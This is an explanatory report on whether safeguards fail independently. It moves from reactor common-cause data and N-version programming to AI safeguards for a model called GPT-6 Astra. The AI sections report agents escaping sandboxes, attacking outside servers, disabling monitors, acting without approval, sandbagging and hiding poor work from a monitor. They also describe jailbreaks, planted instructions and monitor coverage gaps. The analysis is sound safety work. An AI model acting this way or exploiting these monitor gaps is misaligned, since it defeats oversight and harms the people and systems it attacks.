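An AI auditor with no failure data could report that switching off a monitor left the developer with fewer layers against a particular kind of misuse. With evidence that the layers are independent and of similar quality, the auditor could also rank that finding against others about the same kind of misuse. But the auditor could not say that one finding is ten times as serious as another, or add up the ratings to compare two developers.

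## How much does a shared cause of failure change the count?

When layers do not fail independently, the chance that all of them fail can be hundreds of times higher than the count suggests.

Two layers are *independent* if the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. For layers A and B, this means

*P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails)*

where the bar stands for "given that". It follows that the chance of both failing is the product of their separate chances. With three layers, it is not enough for every pair to pass this test. The third layer's chance of failing must also stay the same when the other two have both failed. Layers can have separate owners, suppliers and budgets and still not meet this definition.

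Layers usually lose their independence in one of three ways. Two alarms that need the same power supply have a *shared component*, which an engineer can find by tracing what each alarm needs. Two pumps with separate power supplies may still both fail from a *shared cause*, such as a technician fitting the wrong seal to each. A diagram of the plant won't show this. *Shared difficulty* is harder to notice because nothing has to break. Two radiologists reading the same scans in separate rooms will tend to miss tumours in the same patients, because a tumour hidden behind a rib is hard for both to see.

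The US database of reactor failures separates shared causes from shared components. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) quotes an engineering standard that defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components within a short time from a single shared cause. The definition excludes failures caused by equipment outside the components, such as a failed power supply, which analysts instead build directly into the risk model. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to digital controls. Two redundant programs that fail for the same reason are a common-cause failure in the usual sense, but if one failed controller stops several pumps, the analyst should model the link explicitly.

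### When some failures hit every layer

The simplest model of a shared cause is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable all the layers at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* layers fail is approximately

*P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ*

Suppose each layer fails one time in 100 and a tenth of its failures come from causes shared with the other layers. A shared failure then occurs with probability 0.001, and each layer fails on its own with probability 0.009. Two layers fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108.

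| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The second layer makes harm about nine times less likely, and the third and fourth add almost nothing. Losing the third layer raises the chance of harm by about 8%. For a facility in the top band of consequences, the rating on the nuclear event scale would still rise from Level 1 to Level 2, the same step as for a hundredfold increase in risk. Losing the second layer is serious, although it raises the risk about ninefold rather than a hundredfold.

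However many layers of this kind a plant has, the chance that all of them fail never drops below βp. In terms of the count, they are never worth more than

*1 + log β / log p*

independent layers. With these figures, that is one and a half. If only one failure in 100 is shared, the limit is two. The NRC's old worksheets for reactor findings applied a similar limit to groups of trains that one cause could disable. The event scale's one-level increase for common causes is cruder, because it is worth a whole layer whether the plant has two similar layers or five.

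The model also applies when an inspector has just found a broken layer. The chance that a second layer has also failed is still 1% if the layers are independent, but about 11% if a tenth of failures are shared. The inspector should therefore test the similar layers before counting them, and find out why the broken one failed. If the cause was a one-off, such as a truck backing into a pump, the other layers are probably as good as before. If it was a wrong maintenance instruction, every layer maintained under it is suspect.

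### What reactor data show

Ma and Kvarfordt used events from 1997 to 2015 to estimate how often similar components in American reactors share a failure. On average, about 2% of failure events in a group of two disabled both components. In a group of three, about 1.4% disabled two and 0.5% disabled all three. These fractions are about half the earlier estimates, which used data from 1991 to 2005.

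The figures count events, so they need converting for the beta-factor model. Out of 100 events in a group of two components, 98 disable one component and two disable both. Each component therefore fails about 51 times, twice from a shared cause, so β is about 0.04. If each component fails one time in 100, both fail with probability 0.0005, five times the probability if the components failed independently.

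A third component helps more than the beta-factor model suggests. With the fractions for a group of three, the chance that all three fail is about 0.00014, so adding the third reduces the risk by a factor of three or four. The beta-factor model leaves out this benefit because it assumes every shared cause disables the whole group, whereas most shared causes in the data disabled only two of the three components. Counting the third component as a full extra layer would still greatly overstate its benefit, because a full layer implies a reduction by a factor of 100.

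The shared fraction also varies widely by component and cause. Ma and colleagues report that the general estimates are two to three times higher than average for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, and 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators. The fraction is also two to three times higher than average for failures caused by the environment, including debris and extreme temperatures, and about half the average for faults that arise inside a component, such as wear.

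These differences have led to a dispute about how to rate findings. When the NRC assesses a failed component, it includes the chance that the same cause would have disabled the others. Plant operators objected that this chance is averaged over all causes, including many that had nothing to do with the failure in question. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC responded by estimating a separate fraction for each of five groups of causes. But the groups often don't match the deficiencies that inspectors find, and the estimates combine data from dissimilar components. The researchers currently prefer fractions specific to each type of component.

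Better estimates will be hard to get because common-cause failures have become rare. The database has about 33 a year for 1997 to 2001 but only 3.3 a year for 2017 to 2020, and only two of the later events disabled a whole group. EPRI's *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (2026), a presentation from the electricity industry's research institute, warns that if analysts divide so few events into smaller categories, their starting assumptions will dominate the results. Analysts can also interpret the same event differently, even though several people review each classification (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, 2021).

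The data mostly concern similar components in the same system, such as two identical pumps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes this to how it collects the data, and says analysts rarely group components across systems. The database is therefore little help in finding the shared fraction for an alarm and a relief valve. Layer counts often combine unlike safeguards such as these, so an assessor can use the method from nuclear power but not the numbers.

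### One wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about six metres, and this one was more than twice as high.

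The water left only one of the station's 13 diesel generators able to supply power. It wrecked the pumps that used seawater to carry heat away from the reactors, and flooded electrical switchgear and some of the backup batteries. The fuel in all three reactors melted.

Before the flood, an assessor could have credited a reactor with two diesel generators, its batteries and connections to neighbouring units. The generators even differed in design, since some were cooled by air instead of seawater. Two of the air-cooled generators survived the flood but couldn't deliver power because water had reached their switchgear. Only the generator at Unit 6 kept working, and it supplied both Units 5 and 6. Those reactors were already shut down, and their fuel stayed intact.

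Data on routine generator failures would not have predicted this. When a generator fails to start, the cause usually doesn't affect the others, so the fraction of failures that are shared is small, but in a deep flood it is close to 1. The earthquake had also started the scenario by cutting the grid connection, so the layers were not independent of the initiating event either.

The right count therefore depends on the scenario. If an inspector had found one broken generator at the station in 2010, several layers would have remained against an ordinary power cut. If the inspector had found instead that TEPCO had underestimated the highest wave, the finding would have involved no broken equipment, but almost no layers would have remained against a large tsunami. An assessor who rated both findings against the ordinary power cut would have rated the broken generator as more serious.

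### When the same cases are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts and nothing disables them. The theory comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. Supporters hoped that the programs would fail independently because different teams wrote them.

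Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they probably would not. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write the program. The difficulty of an input is the proportion of them whose program would get it wrong. If two programmers are chosen at random and work separately, then

*P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty*

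The average difficulty is the chance that a single program fails, so its square is the chance that two independent programs both fail. The variance is the added chance that both fail. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compared this to tossing two similar coins that don't affect each other, where each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

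The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. Suppose each layer fails on half of the hardest 1% of demands and on 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1%, so in an ordinary test it looks like a standard layer.

| Layers | Chance that all fail | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00995 | same |
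| 2 | 0.0025 | 25 times higher |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 1,300 times higher |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 64,000 times higher |

When one layer has failed, there is about a 50% chance that the demand was one of the hard ones, so the second layer fails about 25% of the time. If both have failed, the demand was almost certainly hard, and a third layer fails about half the time. Each further layer roughly halves the risk, so the risk keeps falling, unlike in the beta-factor model. But a later layer that seems to stop 99% of failures stops only about half of those that reach it.

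Eckhardt and Lee give a less extreme example for software. The average program fails on one input in 5,000, and even on the hardest inputs only 10% of programs fail. Having five programs vote reduces failures by a factor of about 100, whereas assuming independence would predict a factor of more than 100,000. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer would need 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent. On inputs that most programs get wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely, whereas adding layers still helps because only one has to succeed.

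These figures also depend on how often hard demands arise. An attacker who can search for hard demands will make them more than 1% of the total. If every demand in the example were hard, two layers would fail together 25% of the time, even though neither layer had got worse.

### Can diversity do better than independence?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods, and showed that such diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes

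*P(both fail) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance*

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than independent programs would.

Suppose layer A still fails on half of its hardest 1% of demands, but layer B rarely fails on those and often fails on a different 1%. Both layers then fail together on about 0.007% of demands. This is slightly better than the 0.01% for independent layers, and about 34 times better than the 0.25% for two layers with the same weakness.

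A little overlap removes the advantage over independence. If a tenth of A's hard demands are also hard for B, both layers fail on about 0.03% of demands, three times the independent figure. Developers who want diverse layers therefore need to know which cases each layer gets wrong, because using different methods is weak evidence of diversity on its own. Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs' remaining failures more alike.

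### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for every program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

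Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

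The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed involved programs from both universities, so the errors had not simply come from one of them. Some were gaps in the students' reasoning. One condition required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students did this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but more than one forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, as the theory of shared difficulty would suggest.

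Knight and Leveson tested one problem with fairly short programs, and they did not claim that having several versions was useless. Their later figures show that it helped a good deal, since one program failed on 0.07% of cases on average and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% of cases. Anyone who assumed independence would have expected a system nearly 40 times as reliable as the real one.

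The result angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

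In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. They could find no statistical test of independence in the experiment with six programs. Counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The reply's strongest evidence is a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, whose programmers used a method close to the critics' own. The team that analysed the failures included Kelly and, according to Knight and Leveson, also rejected independence.

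The evidence favours Knight and Leveson's view that separate development does not guarantee independent failures. It is less clear how far a better process can reduce the overlap. Lyu's later paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation between faults a "debatable topic". The question has become practical again because language models make extra programs easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions from one specification.

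### Can tests prove that layers are independent?

Tests of individual layers can show whether the layers fail together only if every layer receives the same demands. Ordinary operation rarely provides this evidence, because a demand that the first layer stops never reaches the second. A tester has to send each demand to every layer separately and record which layers fail.

Joint tests can expose a serious dependence with fairly few trials. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 realistic demands through three layers that each fail 1% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the tester will almost certainly see no demand on which all three fail. The tester should expect about three such failures in the beta-factor example and about four in the shared-difficulty example, so even one would be a strong reason to lower the count.

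Proving independence is much harder. If there are no joint failures in 3,000 demands, the tester can be 95% confident only that the joint rate is below one in 1,000. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million demands, as many as for a single safeguard of that reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to N-version programming, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments. An assessor who counts three layers is therefore relying partly on an engineering argument about why they should fail separately, however many tests they have passed.

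### Can another safeguard make things worse?

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that an extra layer can increase the risk in practice, although it never does in either model. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why this could make the facilities less secure. The first was common-mode error, since any new guard might help attackers from inside. The second was social shirking, in which guards make less effort because they expect others to act. The third was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected.

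Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that Sagan's result depended heavily on his assumptions, though he agreed that guards do not behave like independent machine parts. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and every additional guard reduces each guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed this to a proportional loss of 15%, then 5%. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

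| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered the proportional version more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think six guards are useless. He also gave reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stand its ground. A site with more guards can also require two people for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one insider to cause a disaster.

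Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at a real site. Bunn suggested measuring its strength by comparing guard forces of different sizes in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. He acknowledged that guards know when an exercise is under way, which probably makes them less likely to shirk.

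Sagan's argument matters most when an inspector recommends a remedy. If a company responds to a missed alarm by adding a second person to watch the same screen, both may become less attentive, so repairing the alarm or adding an automatic cutoff would be safer.

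## Which AI safeguards would qualify as layers?

AI developers use "layer" more loosely than process engineers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers that help prevent harm, limit it or alert staff if another layer fails. In LOPA, an alert is at most part of a layer. OpenAI's monitoring system alone has four "layers", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If an auditor copied such lists, a developer could raise its layer count by dividing its safeguards more finely.

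Under the tests from process safety, a safeguard qualifies as a layer if it can stop the scenario alone, it acts in time, it does not need another safeguard already in the count, and an outsider can check that it works. Much of the evidence for applying these tests concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and rates as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities.

### The safeguards developers describe

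Developers have four main safeguards against deliberate misuse of a model. *Refusal training* teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. *Classifiers* are separate programs that check the conversation and can block an answer. *Account enforcement* means restricting or banning users who keep seeking dangerous help. *Access limits* reserve the riskiest capabilities for users the developer has vetted.

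OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of classifiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model reads those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's internal activity as it writes and can hold back an answer until a further check clears it. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5 also have two stages, according to the security company NeuralTrust. A probe reads the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model for a decision.

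Other safeguards deal with harm that no user asked for. *Alignment training* teaches the model to act as its developer and users intend. *Containment* keeps it away from other systems. During training, OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes and virtual machines and disconnects the computing cluster from the internet. It has also reduced standing permissions, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Monitors read an agent's reasoning and actions, people approve some of its actions, and staff or software can stop it.

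In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The guidelines combine alignment, containment and monitoring, with an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses the run (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make the safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

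### A person seeking help with a virus

Suppose someone with no laboratory training and an ordinary ChatGPT account spends several weeks asking Astra to troubleshoot experiments with a dangerous virus.

| Safeguard | Stops it alone? | In time? | Needs another safeguard listed here? | Can an outsider check it? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | One layer |
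| Classifiers, all tiers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with special access | One layer |
| Account bans | Yes, unless the person opens another account | Probably | Yes, the classifiers | Partly | No |
| Access limits | No | Yes | Yes, refusals and classifiers | Partly | No |

Refusal training is a difficult case because the model that refuses is also the source of the dangerous help. In LOPA, a safeguard cannot count if the initiating event disables it. A plain request for help with a virus does not disable the model's training, so refusals can count as a layer against it. But a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around the refusals, both starts the scenario and attacks the safeguard. The failure rate for refusals therefore has to come from tests with jailbreaks. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, but this does not add a second layer because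 it is a setting of the same model.

The two tiers of classifiers count as one layer because both have to work, like an alarm and the operator who responds to it. If the first tier misses a conversation, the second never processes it. The two stages that NeuralTrust describes at Anthropic count as one layer for the same reason.

OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a reason to count them separately, though they may still fail together. Four private companies also tested them for jailbreaks and could see which stage had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

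Account bans don't qualify as an independent layer, because OpenAI chooses which accounts to review based on what its monitors flag. A person whose requests never trigger a classifier will probably keep their account.

Whether an access limit counts as a separate layer depends on how the developer enforces it. OpenAI lets ordinary users talk to Astra and relies on its refusals and classifiers to withhold the riskier help. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights and extra safeguards, to everyone (Anthropic). Someone without access to Mythos 5 can't use it even if its classifiers fail, so that limit could count as its own layer.

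Such a limit would still fail if an attacker took over a vetted user's account. In OpenAI's measurements, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a software attack with the standard safeguards, and 92% with "Daybreak Blue", the access OpenAI gives to verified defenders. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue.

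### An agent that tries to leave its sandbox

In the second scenario, an agent in a training run tries to reach the internet and break into another company's servers.

| Safeguard | Stops it alone? | In time? | Needs another safeguard listed here? | Can an outsider check it? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | No, the scenario starts when it fails | No | No | Partly | No |
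| Containment, including permissions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with special access | One layer |
| Monitoring, with the ability to stop the run | Yes | Usually | Yes, if an escaped agent could switch it off | Yes, with special access | One layer, if an escaped agent cannot reach it |
| Human approval | Only if something outside the model enforces it | Yes | Often, alignment training | Yes | No |

#### Alignment as the frequency of the initiating event

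OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against harmful behaviour by the model, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it "one layer of safety". Alignment cannot be a layer in this scenario, because an agent that attacks another company has already departed from its training. It belongs in the estimate of how often the scenario starts, as does the sign that reminds drivers to check the level in the storage tank, but it could still reduce the risk more than any layer does.

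OpenAI has some evidence on this frequency. It replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitor or deleting data without approval, in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600. That is less than half the number for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, at a rate below 0.01%. This figure includes only attempts that Anthropic's monitoring caught.

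The frequency can change greatly with the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. UK AISI warned that Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

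#### Containment

A single component of a sandbox rarely counts as a layer. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges modelled on the programs that run code, read files and filter network traffic in OpenAI's own systems. Astra broke through in 10 of them. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components alone, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them.

An assessor could count the whole arrangement as one layer. The network perimeter might count as a second, but only with evidence that it would contain an agent that had already escaped its virtual machine. OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack the arrangement, so an outside evaluator would need similar access to check the result.

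#### Monitoring that comes too late

A monitor counts as a layer only if it triggers a response that stops the agent in time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security). The company is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes in its most advanced training runs (NDTV Profit). If all three 30-minute limits applied to one run, an agent could act for up to 90 minutes before anyone stopped it.

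That is probably soon enough for an attack that requires new ways to break into well-defended software. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to find its first working attack on a browser and up to 12 hours to find one for an operating system. OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its improved monitoring. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, this monitoring would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

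Ninety minutes is far too long if the agent can do the damage with one command, such as deleting a database. Astra's monitor for outside customers runs alongside the agent's work, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. The same safeguard can count in one scenario and not in another, as with the reactor that had five hours to restore cooling, but a log that someone reads the following week would not count in either.

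The monitoring system's four stages also count as fewer than four layers. For most traffic, a lightweight probe screens the activity first. Of the activity it clears, OpenAI sends only a random 5% to the next stage, so the probe is the only check on the other 95%. The most advanced training runs skip the probe and go straight to a reviewing model.

#### Approval that the model has to request

Human approval is a safeguard that often depends on the agent deciding when to ask. OpenAI gives deployed agents a written policy on when to get the user's consent, for example before a purchase. In difficult office tasks, the policy reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy works through the same training that is supposed to make the agent careful anyway, so it is not a separate layer.

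In UK AISI's tests, Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An approval step would be independent of the model if the software refused to run a command until a person had clicked a button. OpenAI's coding tool has a similar step called Auto-review, which blocks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. The check is independent, but the reviewer is another model rather than a person.

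### Policies, evaluations and gaps in coverage

Frontier safety policies set conditions under which a developer will halt development or deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a promise cannot block an answer or close a network connection, so it would not qualify as a layer by itself. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run when they cannot rule out that an alarm is real does contribute to a layer, because it forms the response half of the monitoring system. An auditor can test it by checking how long staff took to respond to past alerts. In one case in September, a person began reviewing the breach three minutes after the alert, The Tribune reports.

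Capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with an attack or carry one out, do not count either. They resemble pipe inspections, which can prevent a leak but usually fail the tests for a layer. An evaluation can keep a dangerous model from being released, but it does not stop someone who is already misusing the model. Evaluations can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff found failures during internal use that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to the model. A model can also score below its ability. Astra's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to do badly.

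Evaluations still affect the count because developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of two older models. If an evaluation underestimated a model's capabilities, the developer could leave out several safeguards at once.

A safeguard may also cover only some of a developer's products. Astra's monitor for harmful actions can pause a conversation in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI does not use the monitor on the Chat Completions API, one of the two main routes for software developers, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. For some requests on the other route, the Responses API, the monitor can send alerts but cannot link the requests into one conversation or pause it automatically. For those requests, the monitor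 is a layer only if the customer responds to the alerts in time. An assessor therefore needs to count the layers on each route separately, and an attacker will presumably choose the route with the fewest.

### Does any safeguard fail only once in 100 times?

The table compares the nuclear event scale's once-in-100 standard with OpenAI's published results for Astra. Some tests cover a single safeguard, and others cover the model together with its other protections.

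| What was tested | Inputs | Who measured it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Severe biology requests, including some from real users | OpenAI | 0.2% |
| Refusals | Severe biology jailbreaks | OpenAI | 1.8% |
| Refusals | Cyber jailbreaks | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Model with safeguards | Biology requests that it should refuse | SecureBio | 17.1% |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Automated attacks, per query | OpenAI | 0.21% |
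| Model with safeguards | Planted instructions, up to 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 8.5% |
| Sandbox components | Attacks by Astra | OpenAI | 45% |
| Monitor that sees reasoning and actions | Attacks on a decoy server | OpenAI | 0% |
| First stage of the monitor in use at OpenAI | Deliberately poor coding that Astra had orders to hide | OpenAI | 97.9% |

Three of the results are failure rates below 1 in 100. OpenAI measured all three itself, each on a particular kind of input. The monitor caught every attack on the decoy server, where the actions were plainly incriminating, but missed nearly all the deliberately poor coding, because bad work can look like an honest mistake. A single failure rate for the monitor would therefore be meaningless.

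Refusals also seem to work much better on ordinary dangerous requests than on jailbreaks. The uncertainty range for Astra's failure rate on severe biology jailbreaks is 0.5% to 3.2%, so refusals might meet the standard. But OpenAI chose jailbreaks that were designed to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 5.7% of the ordinary severe requests and 89.7% of these jailbreaks. Astra's rate could rise in the same way once attackers write prompts for it. OpenAI searched for and found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software attacks, then took measures against them.

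Independent testing gave worse results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it answered 17.1% of the requests it should have refused. On that evidence, the refusals and classifiers together reduce such answers by less than a factor of ten, whereas two standard layers would reduce them by a factor of 10,000. However, SecureBio and OpenAI may differ on which requests should be refused, and SecureBio noted in its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives can vary widely in risk.

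Planted instructions are commands hidden in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it. Inside and outside measurements of how often they succeed differ partly because of the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeded 0.21% of the time, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured 8.5%. Its attacks were probably also harder to resist, which would explain some of the remaining difference.

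Repeated attempts make it hard to say what a "demand" is. A storage tank might overfill once in ten years, but someone can rephrase a question to a chatbot many times in an afternoon. A safeguard that fails on 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

One bad answer may not be enough to cause harm. OpenAI argues that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Suppose the person needs ten useful answers, and each request succeeds 17.1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is about one in 50 million with one attempt at each, but about one in five with ten attempts at each. Account bans limit the number of attempts, so they could matter more here than a better refusal rate, even though they do not count as a layer.

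## Do AI safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025) asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* which weaknesses different methods of making AI safe share. If equally reliable methods all fail in the same circumstances, a developer gains nothing by using more than one.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques, most of which train a model to behave well, and seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

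- **Cost:** developers are unwilling to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
- **Narrow training:** training on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
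- **Checking:** judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly in others.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the model's answers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
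| Another AI rates the answers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two AIs debate before a human judge | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers alter the model's internal activity | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Scientist AI", which explains but has no goals | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
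| A person splits tasks among weaker AIs and trains a new model on the results | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. They share five of the seven failure conditions, and the second and third also share collusion. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

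The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call exploratory, rather than measurements. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible, so two techniques could share a failure condition that rarely arises. Some entries also conflict with the text. The table lists the last technique, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Adding these would give it four weaknesses instead of two and weaken the case for it as one of the most promising techniques. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, is vulnerable to bad generalisation in both the table and the detailed analysis, but the later discussion omits this. The entries for the three cheap techniques are consistent with the text, so the main finding stands.

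That finding has a limited effect on a layer count. Dung and Mai exclude monitoring, safety evaluations and governance from their analysis. Alignment training does not count as a layer against an agent that is already misbehaving, so its shared weaknesses mean only that misbehavior, the initiating event, could be more frequent than a developer expects. Researchers have begun to measure whether the safeguards outside the model also fail together.

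### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Many of those outside safeguards are language models that read what another model writes or does. If all language models had the same blind spots, adding a second one as a monitor would add little protection.

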